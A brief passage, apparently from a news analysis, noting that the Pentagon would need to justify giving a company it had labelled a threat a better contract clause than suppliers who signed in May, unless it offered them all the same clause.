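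The Pentagon would also have to explain why a company it had called a threat got a better clause than the suppliers that signed in May. It could avoid that by offering all those suppliers the same clause.
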